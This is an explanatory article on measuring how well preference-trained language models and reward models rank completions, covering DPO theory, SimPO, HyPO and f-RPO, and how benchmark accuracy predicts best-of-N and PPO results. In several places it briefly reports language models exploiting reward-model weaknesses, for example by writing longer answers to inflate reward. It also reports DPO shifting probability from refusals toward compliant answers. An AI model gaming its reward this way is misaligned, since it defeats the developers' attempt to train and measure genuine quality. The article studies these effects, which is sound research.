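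Researchers should also include the end-of-text token for both models or for neither. Its probability measures how likely the model is to stop at that point, and preference training can change it a lot. Suppose the totals in the example above leave it out, and training raised the probability of stopping after B from 0.02 to 0.9. Including the token adds 3.8 to B's change, raising it to +5.8. If the probability of stopping after A didn't change, B now ranks above A, which stays at +5, and the order is no longer perfect.

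Numerical precision matters more for implicit rewards than for likelihoods, because an implicit reward comes from a small difference between two large, similar numbers. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 512 and 1,024 only to the nearest 4. If a program adds up a long completion's log-probabilities in this format, the rounding error can be as large as the changes in the example. Adding them in 32-bit format avoids that error, though the models' own calculations can still vary.

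Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, by the benchmark's developers, reports this kind of variation for trained reward models. Changing only the number of texts processed at once moved one model's accuracy on 985 UltraFeedback prompts from 76.4% to 77.6%. The article describes errors of 1% to 3% as unavoidable on most results, so researchers should run both models with the same software and settings and treat a one-point change as weak evidence of a real difference.

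Finally, researchers need to know whether either model trained on the test completions. Some developers first use supervised fine-tuning to train the reference model on the preferred completions in the dataset they later use for preference training. This raises the likelihoods the reference model assigns to those completions, so comparing it with the fine-tuned model misses part of the data's effect. If the fine-tuned model trained on the test pairs themselves, high accuracy may only reflect memorization. Chen and colleagues note that many models have no documented training data, which makes this hard to rule out with old public datasets. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on completions written after both models finished training.

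## Does preference training make a model rank completions better?

Preference training barely improved how well the models of 2023 and 2024 ranked completions by likelihood, compared with their reference models. It should have helped, because it lowers a loss that depends on ranked pairs. Newer training methods improve likelihood ranking by a few percentage points, but a model that ranks better doesn't always write better answers.

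### Fourteen models and six datasets

Chen and colleagues collected the main evidence by ranking existing completions with 14 open language models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma 7B (2024). Four of the models had preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tülu 2 DPO 7B, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. The other ten had only pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 1,000 examples at a time from six datasets and ranked the completions by total likelihood and by length-normalised likelihood. They concluded that most preference-trained models rank less than 60% of common preference data correctly.

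The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 14 models.

| Dataset | Measure | Chance level | Length-normalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | Pairs | 50% | 49.5–52.9% | 45.5–46.7% |
| HH-RLHF, training | Pairs | 50% | 52.6–55.6% | 46.0–47.0% |
| SHP, test | Pairs | 50% | 40.6–45.3% | 23.1–24.8% |
| SHP, training | Pairs | 50% | 56.3–60.3% | 35.1–35.9% |
| AlpacaFarm | Pairs | 50% | 49.8–55.6% | 39.1–42.1% |
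| Synthetic Instruct | Pairs | 50% | 56.6–95.1% | 65.9–79.6% |
| StackExchange | Exact match | Shown only in a chart | 28.3–33.2% | 12.7–22.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Exact match | 4.2% | 2.1–3.5% | 1.2–1.8% |

The 60% figure covers tests with very different chance levels. A score of 55% is slightly better than guessing on pairs, but far better than guessing on UltraFeedback, where the whole order of four completions has to match. On StackExchange, the chance level depends on how many answers each question has. The paper marks that level in a chart but gives no number for it, so its tables alone don't show whether 33% is a good score.

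The ten models without preference training also score below 60% on every dataset except Synthetic Instruct, so the figure doesn't show what the training changed. Synthetic Instruct is easy for almost any language model. With length normalisation, GPT-2 ranks 81.5% of its pairs correctly and the pretrained Llama 2 7B ranks 93.6% correctly. Gemma 7B IT has the lowest score, 56.6%, which may be an error, since the paper's AlpacaFarm scores for that model are also inconsistent with each other.

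### Length and ties

On the SHP test pairs, total likelihood gives almost the same score for every model. GPT-2 gets 23.9% and Gemma 7B gets 24.2%, although Gemma is a far better language model. This is probably because total likelihood is usually higher for the shorter comment. A scorer that always picked the shorter comment would get 24% if the more popular comment were longer in 76% of pairs. Total likelihood is therefore close to a measure of length on this dataset, so the effect of any training would be hard to detect with it.

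Every model also does better on SHP's training pairs than on its test pairs. Memorisation can't explain this for GPT-2, which is older than the dataset but still scores 56.9% on the training pairs and 40.6% on the test pairs with length normalisation. The two samples must differ in some other way, perhaps in how often the more popular comment is the longer one.

On UltraFeedback, all the scores are below the 4.2% expected from guessing. The 14 models average 2.6% with length normalisation and 1.5% without. Ties in the gold order lower the chance level if they count as failures, but they can't explain both averages. A random order would score 2.6% if 38% of prompts had a tie and 1.5% if 64% did. Both averages come from the same dataset, so the share of ties must be the same for both.

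Ties and length together can explain both. Suppose 28% of prompts have a tie, which is the share with a tie for first place in UltraFeedback's gold scores. Guessing would then match the whole order on 3.0% of prompts, and the length-normalised average is within a standard error of that. Total likelihood does worse than guessing because it favours short completions. On AlpacaFarm, it gets 41% of pairs right on average. If it did the same on UltraFeedback, and its orders scattered around the reverse of the gold order as in a Mallows model, it would match the whole order on 1.8% of prompts without ties. With 28% of prompts tied, that becomes 1.3% of all prompts, close to the 1.5% observed. Because the 41% comes from another dataset, this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

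### Before and after training

Two of the preference-trained models have their reference models in the same tables, which allows a direct comparison. The scores here use length normalisation.

| Dataset | Zephyr, before → after DPO | Tülu 2, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 49.5 → 50.9% | 51.8 → 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF, training | 55.6 → 55.4% | 54.6 → 54.0% |
| SHP, test | 43.9 → 42.5% | 44.4 → 45.3% |
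| SHP, training | 57.6 → 56.7% | 59.3 → 59.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | 54.5 → 54.3% | 53.2 → 53.4% |
| Synthetic Instruct | 94.3 → 95.1% | 94.3 → 94.4% |
| StackExchange | 32.2 → 33.0% | 32.8 → 32.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 2.7 → 3.5% | 2.9 → 2.7% |

Zephyr improves on four rows and gets worse on four. Its average change is 0.1 percentage points, and Tülu's rounds to 0.0. Total likelihood changes even less, by at most 0.7 points for either model.

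Zephyr, which was trained on pairs from UltraFeedback, gets the full order right on 35 in 1,000 prompts from that dataset, instead of 27. That is a large relative gain, but Zephyr still gets the order wrong on more than 96% of the prompts. The gain is 0.8 percentage points, and if the two models' successes are independent, the standard error of the difference is also 0.8 points. If Zephyr got the same 27 prompts right plus eight more, the standard error would be only 0.3 points, so the published totals aren't enough to tell whether the gain is real.

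### What perfect training could correct

Chen and colleagues worked out how a model would rank completions if DPO or RLHF reached its goal exactly. Suppose a share α of raters prefers the better completion $y_w$ to the worse one $y_l$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is lowest when the difference in implicit rewards predicts exactly that share:

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big) = \alpha$$

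Each implicit reward is β times the change in a completion's log-probability. Solving for the perfectly trained model π* gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The last term is how far training shifts the model towards the better completion. Perfect training corrects the ranking if the reference model favours the worse completion by less than this amount, but leaves it wrong if the margin is larger.

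The table shows the largest error that perfect training can correct, in nats (units of natural log-probability). The formula gives infinity when raters are unanimous, so Chen and colleagues counted unanimity among four raters as 99.9% agreement.

| β | Three of four raters agree | All four agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 691 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 69 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The figures for unanimous raters depend heavily on the assumption that 99.9% of people prefer the chosen completion. If only 90% do, four raters will still all choose it 66% of the time, but the correctable error with β at 0.1 is 22 nats instead of 69.

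The team used this formula to calculate the share of AlpacaFarm pairs that a perfectly trained model would rank correctly, which they call "idealized ranking accuracy". Developers don't always publish β, so the team tried five values from 0.01 to 10. Ranking by total likelihood, Zephyr had an idealized accuracy of 90% to 100%, but its actual accuracy was 42%. With length normalisation, the idealized accuracy was 86% to 100% and the actual accuracy was 54%. Across the four preference-trained models and both scoring methods, actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the median idealized accuracy.

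The ideal for total likelihood looks much too high. With β at 10, perfect training corrects errors of at most 0.69 nats. Zephyr's reference model starts with 41.5% of pairs right, so the ideal could reach 90% only if nearly half of all pairs had errors that small. Total log-probabilities of whole answers usually differ by far more, so the lowest ideal should be close to 42%. The published figure may be a calculation error.

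The length-normalised ideal has a different problem. The correction of 11 nats applies to a completion's total log-probability, so if both completions have 100 tokens, the correction is only 0.11 nats per token. Chen and colleagues put per-token averages into the formula but appear to have kept the full 11 nats. For completions of this length, that would overstate the effect of perfect training by a factor of about 100.

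The ideal also assumes that the model was trained on the same pairs it is tested on. The test here used AlpacaFarm, so some of the gap may arise because training carries over poorly to new data. The size of the gap is doubtful, but the observed scores of 40–42% by total likelihood and 53–54% with length normalisation don't depend on the ideal.

The formula also assumes that a model can adjust every pair without affecting the others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example in which this assumption fails. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. When 50 of 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO gives the three responses probabilities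 of 47%, 21% and 32%, which ranks the best response last. With ten comparisons of each pair, the probabilities are 21%, 48% and 31%, and the best response ranks first.

No value of θ ranks all three responses correctly here, because the third can never be less probable than both of the others. A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but they also affect many completions at once.

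### What the loss has to reach

Real training stops well before the ideal. A second result from Chen and colleagues shows how low the loss on a pair has to fall before its ranking becomes correct. Let $c$ be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the worse completion, and Δ the number by which the model in training favours the better one. The DPO loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta + c)\big)$$

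Suppose a model starts DPO training with the preferred completion's log-probability c nats below the other completion's. The loss on this pair starts at 0.69, and the model ranks the pair correctly once the loss falls below −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1, the loss must fall below 0.31 to correct an error of 10 nats, and below 0.007 to correct an error of 50 nats.

Long answers easily produce errors of this size. In one pair from HH-RLHF, a user has just said they will check reviews of a VPN service. The preferred reply is about 150 words of further advice, and the other is "You're welcome." The reference model, a version of Pythia 2.8B, favours the short reply by 458 nats. With β at 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the trained model favoured the preferred reply. In the experiment the loss was 3.05, above its starting value of 0.69, so training had made the model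 favour the short reply even more.

Chen and colleagues observe that pairs like this are much longer than the pairs that are easy to learn. But their examples of easy pairs are hard to trust. In one, they report that the reference model disfavours the reply "What is a twice-baked potato?" by 676 nats. Even a model that chose at random from 50,000 tokens would lose only about 11 nats per token, or roughly 100 for the whole reply, so the printed number probably doesn't match the printed text.

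The training runs fit the theory. The team trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Most of the fall in the loss came from pairs the model already ranked correctly, as it favored the preferred completion more strongly. DPO improved the rankings substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

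Pretrained Pythia 2.8B ranks about 47% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by total likelihood. If a model starts there and training corrects a tenth of the remaining 53%, accuracy rises to about 52%. The true gain is smaller because training also makes the model misrank some pairs it had ranked correctly.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why DPO stops correcting wrongly ranked pairs too early, an effect it calls premature satisfaction. A pair's gradient weight depends on how far training has already shifted the model's preference between the two completions, not on whether the model ranks them correctly. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model ranks it wrongly. If the reference model favors the rejected completion by 50 nats and β is 0.1, the weight falls to 0.08 when training has removed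 half of that gap, and to 0.007 at the point where the ranking would flip.

### From two completions to four

Chen and colleagues prove both results only for pairs, but they extend easily to longer rankings. Likelihood gives each completion a single number, so completions A, B, C and D are in the right order whenever the pairs AB, BC and CD are. Perfect training has to correct all three of these neighbouring pairs, which also makes the other three pairs correct.

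In the earlier example, the reference model gives four longer completions total log-probabilities of −120, −100, −90 and −80, the reverse of the gold order. If people's preferences follow the egg scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, perfect training adds each completion's score divided by β to its log-probability, plus a constant that is the same for all four and omitted from the table.

| | A | B | C | D | Order | Correct pairs |
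|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −100 | −90 | −80 | D, C, B, A | 0 of 6 |
| Perfect training, β = 0.2 | −110 | −95 | −87.5 | −82.5 | D, C, B, A | 0 of 6 |
| Perfect training, β = 0.06 | −86.7 | −83.3 | −81.7 | −88.3 | C, B, A, D | 3 of 6 |
| Perfect training, β = 0.04 | −70 | −75 | −77.5 | −92.5 | A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 |

Pairwise accuracy rises from 0% to 50% as β falls from 0.2 to 0.06, while exact match and best-of-N accuracy stay at zero. The whole order becomes correct only when β is below 0.05, the smallest ratio of score gap to error among the neighbouring pairs (1.0/20 for AB, 0.5/10 for BC and 1.0/10 for CD). *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* proves a condition of the same form for f-RPO, its method for training on whole rankings.

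The condition on the loss extends in the same way. With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall below 0.13 on AB and below 0.31 on both BC and CD. A low average loss doesn't guarantee this, because a very low loss on one pair can offset a loss above the threshold on another.

This may also explain why Zephyr's exact match on UltraFeedback hardly changed. Its training data have two completions per prompt, which are AB for about one prompt in three and never BC or CD. Even if DPO had corrected every pair in the data, the model would have had no direct training in how to order the lower three completions.

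### Later models and training methods

Later studies have found similar results with newer models. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked UltraFeedback's training pairs after DPO and found that length-normalised likelihood ranked only about half of them correctly. Even among the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, likelihood ranked almost half incorrectly.

Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, drops the reference model and trains the length-normalised likelihood directly. Its loss also includes a fixed target margin between the scores of the better and worse completions. On held-out pairs, SimPO's likelihoods matched the preference labels more often than DPO's implicit rewards did.

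HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, keeps the reference model but treats it as neutral on pairs that it ranks wrongly, so any loss below 0.69 means that the trained model ranks the pair correctly. When DPO and HyPO were each applied to the same version of Llama 3 8B with the same data and settings, the DPO model ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly by total likelihood and the HyPO model ranked 60.4% correctly. A judge preferred the HyPO model's answers in 56% of direct comparisons.

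Using a better reference model solves only part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model trained with SimPO gave the rejected completion a higher total likelihood than the chosen one in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs. Differences in length probably cause some of these errors, because SimPO trains the average log-likelihood per token and this test used the total.

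*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (October 2026) has the clearest before-and-after comparison with more than two completions. It starts from base models without instruction tuning, so no earlier preference training affects the result. A reward model ranks five completions for each prompt, and the dataset excludes rankings with small gaps between neighbouring completions. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the gold order and the order by length-normalised likelihood. Guessing would average 0.

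| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| DPO on whole rankings | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Here DPO improves the ranking by many times the standard error, but the gains are small compared with the differences between the base models. The third model ranks completions far better before any preference training than the other two do after it.

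The best version of f-RPO raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's pairwise accuracy from 51.6% to 56.7%, and its accuracy at picking the best of five completions from 23.9% to 28.9% (chance is 20%). These results are better than those of Chen and colleagues partly because the test is easier. The gold orders contain only clear preferences and come from a single reward model, which is more consistent than a group of people.

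Researchers disagree about whether training should concentrate on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, took Chen and colleagues' result as a reason to stop trying to correct these pairs. Their loss gives less weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with this loss had a win rate of 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a judge model, compared with 47.5% when trained with DPO. When they gave wrong pairs extra weight, the model did worse than with DPO.

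HyPO does nearly the opposite of FocalPO and also beats DPO. The two findings are compatible because the methods define a wrong pair differently. FocalPO uses the implicit reward, so it counts a pair as wrong if training has moved it in the wrong direction. HyPO acts on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly by likelihood, even if training is moving them in the right direction. FocalPO's wrong pairs may include more that are mislabelled or unlearnable, while HyPO's include many that DPO stopped pushing too soon.

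*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also uses the likelihood order during training. While the model gives the rejected completion a higher likelihood than the chosen one, the method adds a penalty on the answer that the reference model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

None of these studies measures likelihood ranking in a model with more than eight billion parameters. The results may not hold for the largest current models, which also go through many more stages of training.

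### Ranking accuracy and win rate

To test whether better ranking leads to better answers, Chen and colleagues saved copies of Pythia 2.8B at intervals during DPO training. Each copy answered 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 judged how often its answers beat the reference model's.

Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. With 500 answers, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so small changes mean little. However, the same pattern appeared on test prompts.

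In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the reference model's part of the loss by a constant between 0 and 2. A value of 0 removes the reference model, 1 is ordinary DPO, and higher values hold the model closer to its starting point. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the constant was 1.25 or more. The researchers suspect a model loses some of the writing ability it gained in pretraining when it moves too far from the reference model.

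SimPO shows the same pattern. As Meng and colleagues increased the margin by which the better completion has to outscore the worse one, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell.

Training a model to rank by total likelihood can make its answers worse. Meng and colleagues tested this by training Mistral 7B using SimPO without length normalisation. The better completion is often longer and starts with a lower total likelihood, so the loss forces the model to raise the probability of long texts. The model began to write long, repetitive answers. Its length-adjusted win rate was 11.9%, compared with 21.5% for normal SimPO and 15.1% for DPO.

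Training can also improve a model's rankings without visibly improving its answers. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, DPO on whole rankings made every model tested better at ranking completions by likelihood. But the trained Llama 8B model's answers beat those of its base model only 48.6% of the time, which is within a standard error of no difference. With the total variation version of f-RPO, the win rate was 55.3%.

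A correct ranking of two completions also doesn't show whether other completions have become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies cases in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred completion, so that other answers become more likely. In its experiments, training a model to refuse unsafe requests moved some probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. A ranking test that compares only two refusals would not detect this shift.

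Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, and point out that a model could learn to classify completions very well and still write poor text. They measured it anyway because many training methods are designed to improve it.

Two members of the team, Zhang and Ranganath, later made a stronger argument in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). They set two conditions for evaluating a language model with preference data. First, if the model and its opponent each always give one fixed answer, the model's score must rise with the chance that people prefer its answer. Second, if a model can give many answers, each must count in proportion to how often the model gives it. They prove that only the win rate meets both conditions, either in its plain form or with the preference probabilities rescaled by an increasing function.

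Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it gives full weight to completions the model would almost never write. The proof doesn't rule out using a ranking test to predict the win rate, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this can work while the model is still close to its reference model.

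## Which measure predicts how well a reward model works in use?

Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy both predict fairly well how a reward model will do in best-of-N sampling, and no study has clearly shown that one predicts better than the other. They predict the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. Neither can show whether a reward model will pick good training data from a pool of many prompts.

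### What each use needs

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N completions and the user gets the one with the highest score. The result depends only on which completion scores highest, however small or large its margin.

In reinforcement learning, the language model learns from the differences between the reward model's scores for its own completions. The order of the scores determines which completions become more likely, and the size of the gaps between them determines how fast.

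A developer who filters training data pools completions of many prompts and keeps, say, the top 30%. Completions of different prompts are then ranked against each other, so the reward model's scores have to be comparable between prompts.

The table shows what happens when the scores for a single prompt change.

| Change | Accuracy measures | Best-of-N sampling | Reinforcement learning | Choosing across prompts |
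|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the top two scores | All change | Changes | Changes | May change |
| Swap the bottom two of four | Best-of-N accuracy stays the same | Rarely changes | Changes | May change |
| Halve every gap | All stay the same | Stays the same | Slows down | May change |
| Add 3 to every score | All stay the same | Stays the same | Stays the same on average | May change |

The bonus in the last row doesn't change the result of reinforcement learning. Every completion gets it, and they can't all become more likely because their probabilities add up to one.

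### Ten reward models with known errors

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tests the link between accuracy and results without human judges. The team trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the copy's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench data with 2,733 different prompts.

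The researchers then used each copy to improve Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured how much of the possible gain it achieved. Suppose the language model's answers start with an average gold score of 1.0 and reach 3.0 when the gold model guides the process. If they reach 2.5 with a copy, that copy has achieved 75% of the possible gain.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling, with 1,280 completions per prompt, and 0.61 for PPO. The team calls the relationship weak, because reward models with similar accuracy often achieved quite different gains.

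The correlation for PPO is less certain than it looks. The main experiment used no penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a later experiment with the same reward models, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1.

The ten models also differ only in label noise, whereas real reward models differ in their training data too. The team found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results less well among reward models trained on different amounts of the data than among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

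Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's mistakes were pure noise. Suppose its score is the gold score plus an independent, normally distributed error. The share $d$ of an apparent gain that is real then follows from the pairwise accuracy $P$:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

About 10% of the gain in score is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. In the experiments, some combinations were far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly dropped however hard the team optimised towards the copies. With another, it dropped for nearly every copy, although the accuracies were similar. Mistakes that a language model can exploit do more damage than random ones, but both lower accuracy equally.

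### Five completions instead of two

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also has the most direct comparison of measures. The team collected five completions per prompt, scored the same reward models with nine measures, and calculated how well each predicted the gains. The table leaves out two measures whose results were similar to the others.

| Measure | Correlation, best-of-N sampling | Correlation, PPO |
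|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two completions | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five completions | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Gold rank of the top choice (reciprocal) | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Gold score of the top choice | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The reciprocal rank is the closest of these to best-of-N accuracy. It is 1 if the reward model's top choice is first in the gold ranking, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. It predicts the results of best-of-N sampling no better than pairwise accuracy does.

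Apart from calibration error, the five-completion measures have correlations too close to show which predicts best. Without ties, Kendall's tau must rank the reward models in the same order as pairwise accuracy, so the two must predict equally well. Their published correlations still differ by 0.009 and 0.015, which must be due to random sampling or a few ties. Most of the other differences are no larger.

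Chatterjee's ξ comes first in both columns, but it would be an odd choice for a benchmark because it gives a perfectly reversed ranking the same score as a perfect one. The calculation orders the completions from worst to best by gold score and adds up the absolute differences between neighbours' ranks under the reward model, which stay the same when the reward model's ranking is reversed.

Five completions per prompt give steadier results than two. Across 64 randomly drawn test sets, the correlation for best-of-N sampling varied by 0.039 with two completions and by 0.015 with five.

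Some of that advantage comes from having more text, so the team held the total number of completions fixed, and more completions per prompt meant fewer prompts. For example, 1,000 completions can cover 500 prompts with two completions each, which gives 500 pairs, or 200 prompts with five completions each, which gives 2,000 pairs. Tests with more completions per prompt still generally predicted better, though the advantage shrank as the test grew.

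However, those extra pairs need labels. The team simulated annotators who sort the completions by comparing two at a time and make mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model. Sorting five completions can take seven comparisons, so 700 comparisons cover either 700 prompts with one pair each or about 100 prompts with ten pairs each. For the same number of comparisons, using more completions per prompt still helped to predict the results of best-of-N sampling, but when that number was small, adding completions soon stopped helping. It did not significantly improve predictions for PPO.

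The choice of test completions mattered more than the counting method. For best-of-N sampling, RewardBench's original pairs gave a correlation of 0.753, well above every figure in the table. Pairs of a middling and a poor completion were the best predictors for best-of-N sampling, while pairs of a very good and a middling completion were the best for PPO. The team's explanation is that PPO pushes the language model further, so the reward model has to judge better answers correctly.

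### Best-of-N sampling on outside benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues expected best-of-N accuracy to predict performance in best-of-N sampling better than pairwise accuracy, since best-of-N accuracy and best-of-N sampling both depend on the top choice. They had reward models pick one of five completions for prompts from three outside benchmarks, two of general ability and one of safety. They then compared the resulting ranking of the reward models with the rankings on RMB and the first RewardBench. RMB's best-of-N test generally correlated more strongly with the benchmark results than its pairwise test did, and RewardBench correlated poorly.

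The advantage over pairs is probably small. RMB's leaderboard has eight reward models that output scores, and its two tests rank them in almost the same order. Two adjacent models swap places on helpfulness, and two on harmlessness. If the experiment used these eight models and their overall scores, one such swap could change a Spearman correlation by at most 0.17.

RewardBench 2 provides evidence from far more models. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 completions for each question. The questions came from seven benchmarks in mathematics, code, general knowledge and other areas, and an early version of Tülu 3 8B wrote the completions. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and its average result on these benchmarks was 0.87. RewardBench 2's factuality questions were the best single predictor. Its mathematics questions predicted results in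 mathematics and code especially well, while its Ties questions predicted less, perhaps because none of the seven benchmarks tests that skill.

The 113 models cover a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation more likely, but a developer usually chooses among the best few. Among models with a quarter of the spread, the correlation would be about 0.40 if the scatter around the trend stayed the same. The result also concerns the benchmark's overall score, so it can't show that choosing among four completions predicts better than comparing pairs.

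Two other benchmarks gave similar results. Reward models with higher scores on RM-Bench, which uses pairs of completions, brought larger gains from best-of-N sampling in code and mathematics. Wen and colleagues had each of 26 reward models choose among 32 completions. For 87 Chinese instructions, people judged whether the completions beat a fixed baseline answer. CheemsBench scores predicted the results better than scores on other benchmarks, and benchmarks with GPT labels predicted them less well. The team concludes that human labels matter, though the benchmarks also differ in their prompts.

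### What happens after training

Accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less precisely. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B using PPO with 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and the version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 gave worse results, but all those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the model to roughly the DPO level. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may hide some differences, such as how soon a model began to exploit its reward model's mistakes.

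The reward model's origin made a bigger difference. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve Tülu, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The team advises developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's recipe with their own base model and data instead of using the finished model.

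Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train language models, then asked people to judge the results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 completions for each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each prompt, the top-scored completion became the better one of a training pair, and a completion from a random place in the ranking became the worse one. The team used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. They then collected 12,190 votes on the nine copies through Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers.

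The best and worst of the nine were 44 points apart on the Arena scale, so people would prefer the best one's answers to the worst one's about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained Llama.

Pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes predicted these results best, with a reported overall correlation of 0.77. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost no predictive power, but this is no evidence against using them on completions, because the team used them to compare rankings of 20 chat models based on many votes. A reward model's mistakes on single votes largely average out in such a ranking, so even a mediocre reward model can get it nearly right.

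The team also had the reward models choose among up to 32 completions with known right and wrong answers. The quality of their top choices predicted the Arena results less well than pairwise accuracy on the same material did. This is surprising because the training pairs always included the top-scored completion. Frick and colleagues suggest that measures of the top choices may matter more for methods such as PPO, where the language model keeps writing new completions and has more chances to exploit a weakness in the reward model.

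A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score. The correlation with pairwise accuracy rose to 0.80 when the team used scores near the bottom of each model's range across categories such as mathematics, code and easy prompts. A language model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. But with only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, so the best one's high correlation is probably partly due to luck.

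Later studies also find that accuracy doesn't fully predict how well a reward model works in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters under the same training recipe. The largest gave the best chat results, but a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to better results. With the smallest reward model, the language model tended to increase its reward by writing longer answers. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but the language model soon got worse during PPO with two of them.

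When a judge explains its verdicts, checking its reasons as well as its verdicts may better predict how well it works in use, because a judge that picks the right completion for the wrong reason will probably pick wrong ones later. *R-Align* (2026) finds that the share of correct verdicts only weakly predicts the results of training with such a judge. A stricter score, which also checks the judge's reasons, had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on HelpSteer3.

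### How an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, but that reinforcement learning can be much slower with it than with an inaccurate one. It is the best choice for best-of-N sampling because it orders every pair correctly, so it always ranks the gold best of the N completions first.

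The second result depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the completions that a language model is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two completions that the language model writes independently for the prompt $x$.

Suppose a language model writes each of the four egg answers a quarter of the time. One reward model ranks all four correctly but with tiny gaps between their scores, and the other wrongly ranks B above A.

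| | A | B | C | D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Less accurate but spread out | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.62 |

In best-of-N sampling, the flat model always picks A if it is available, and the other picks B. In reinforcement learning, each completion is adjusted in proportion to its probability times the gap between its score and the average score. After one such step with a step size of 1, the share of correct answers, A and B together, rises from 50% to 50.1% under the flat model and to 58.5% under the other. With unlimited training, the flat model would lead to A and the other to B. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, so the speed of improvement matters.

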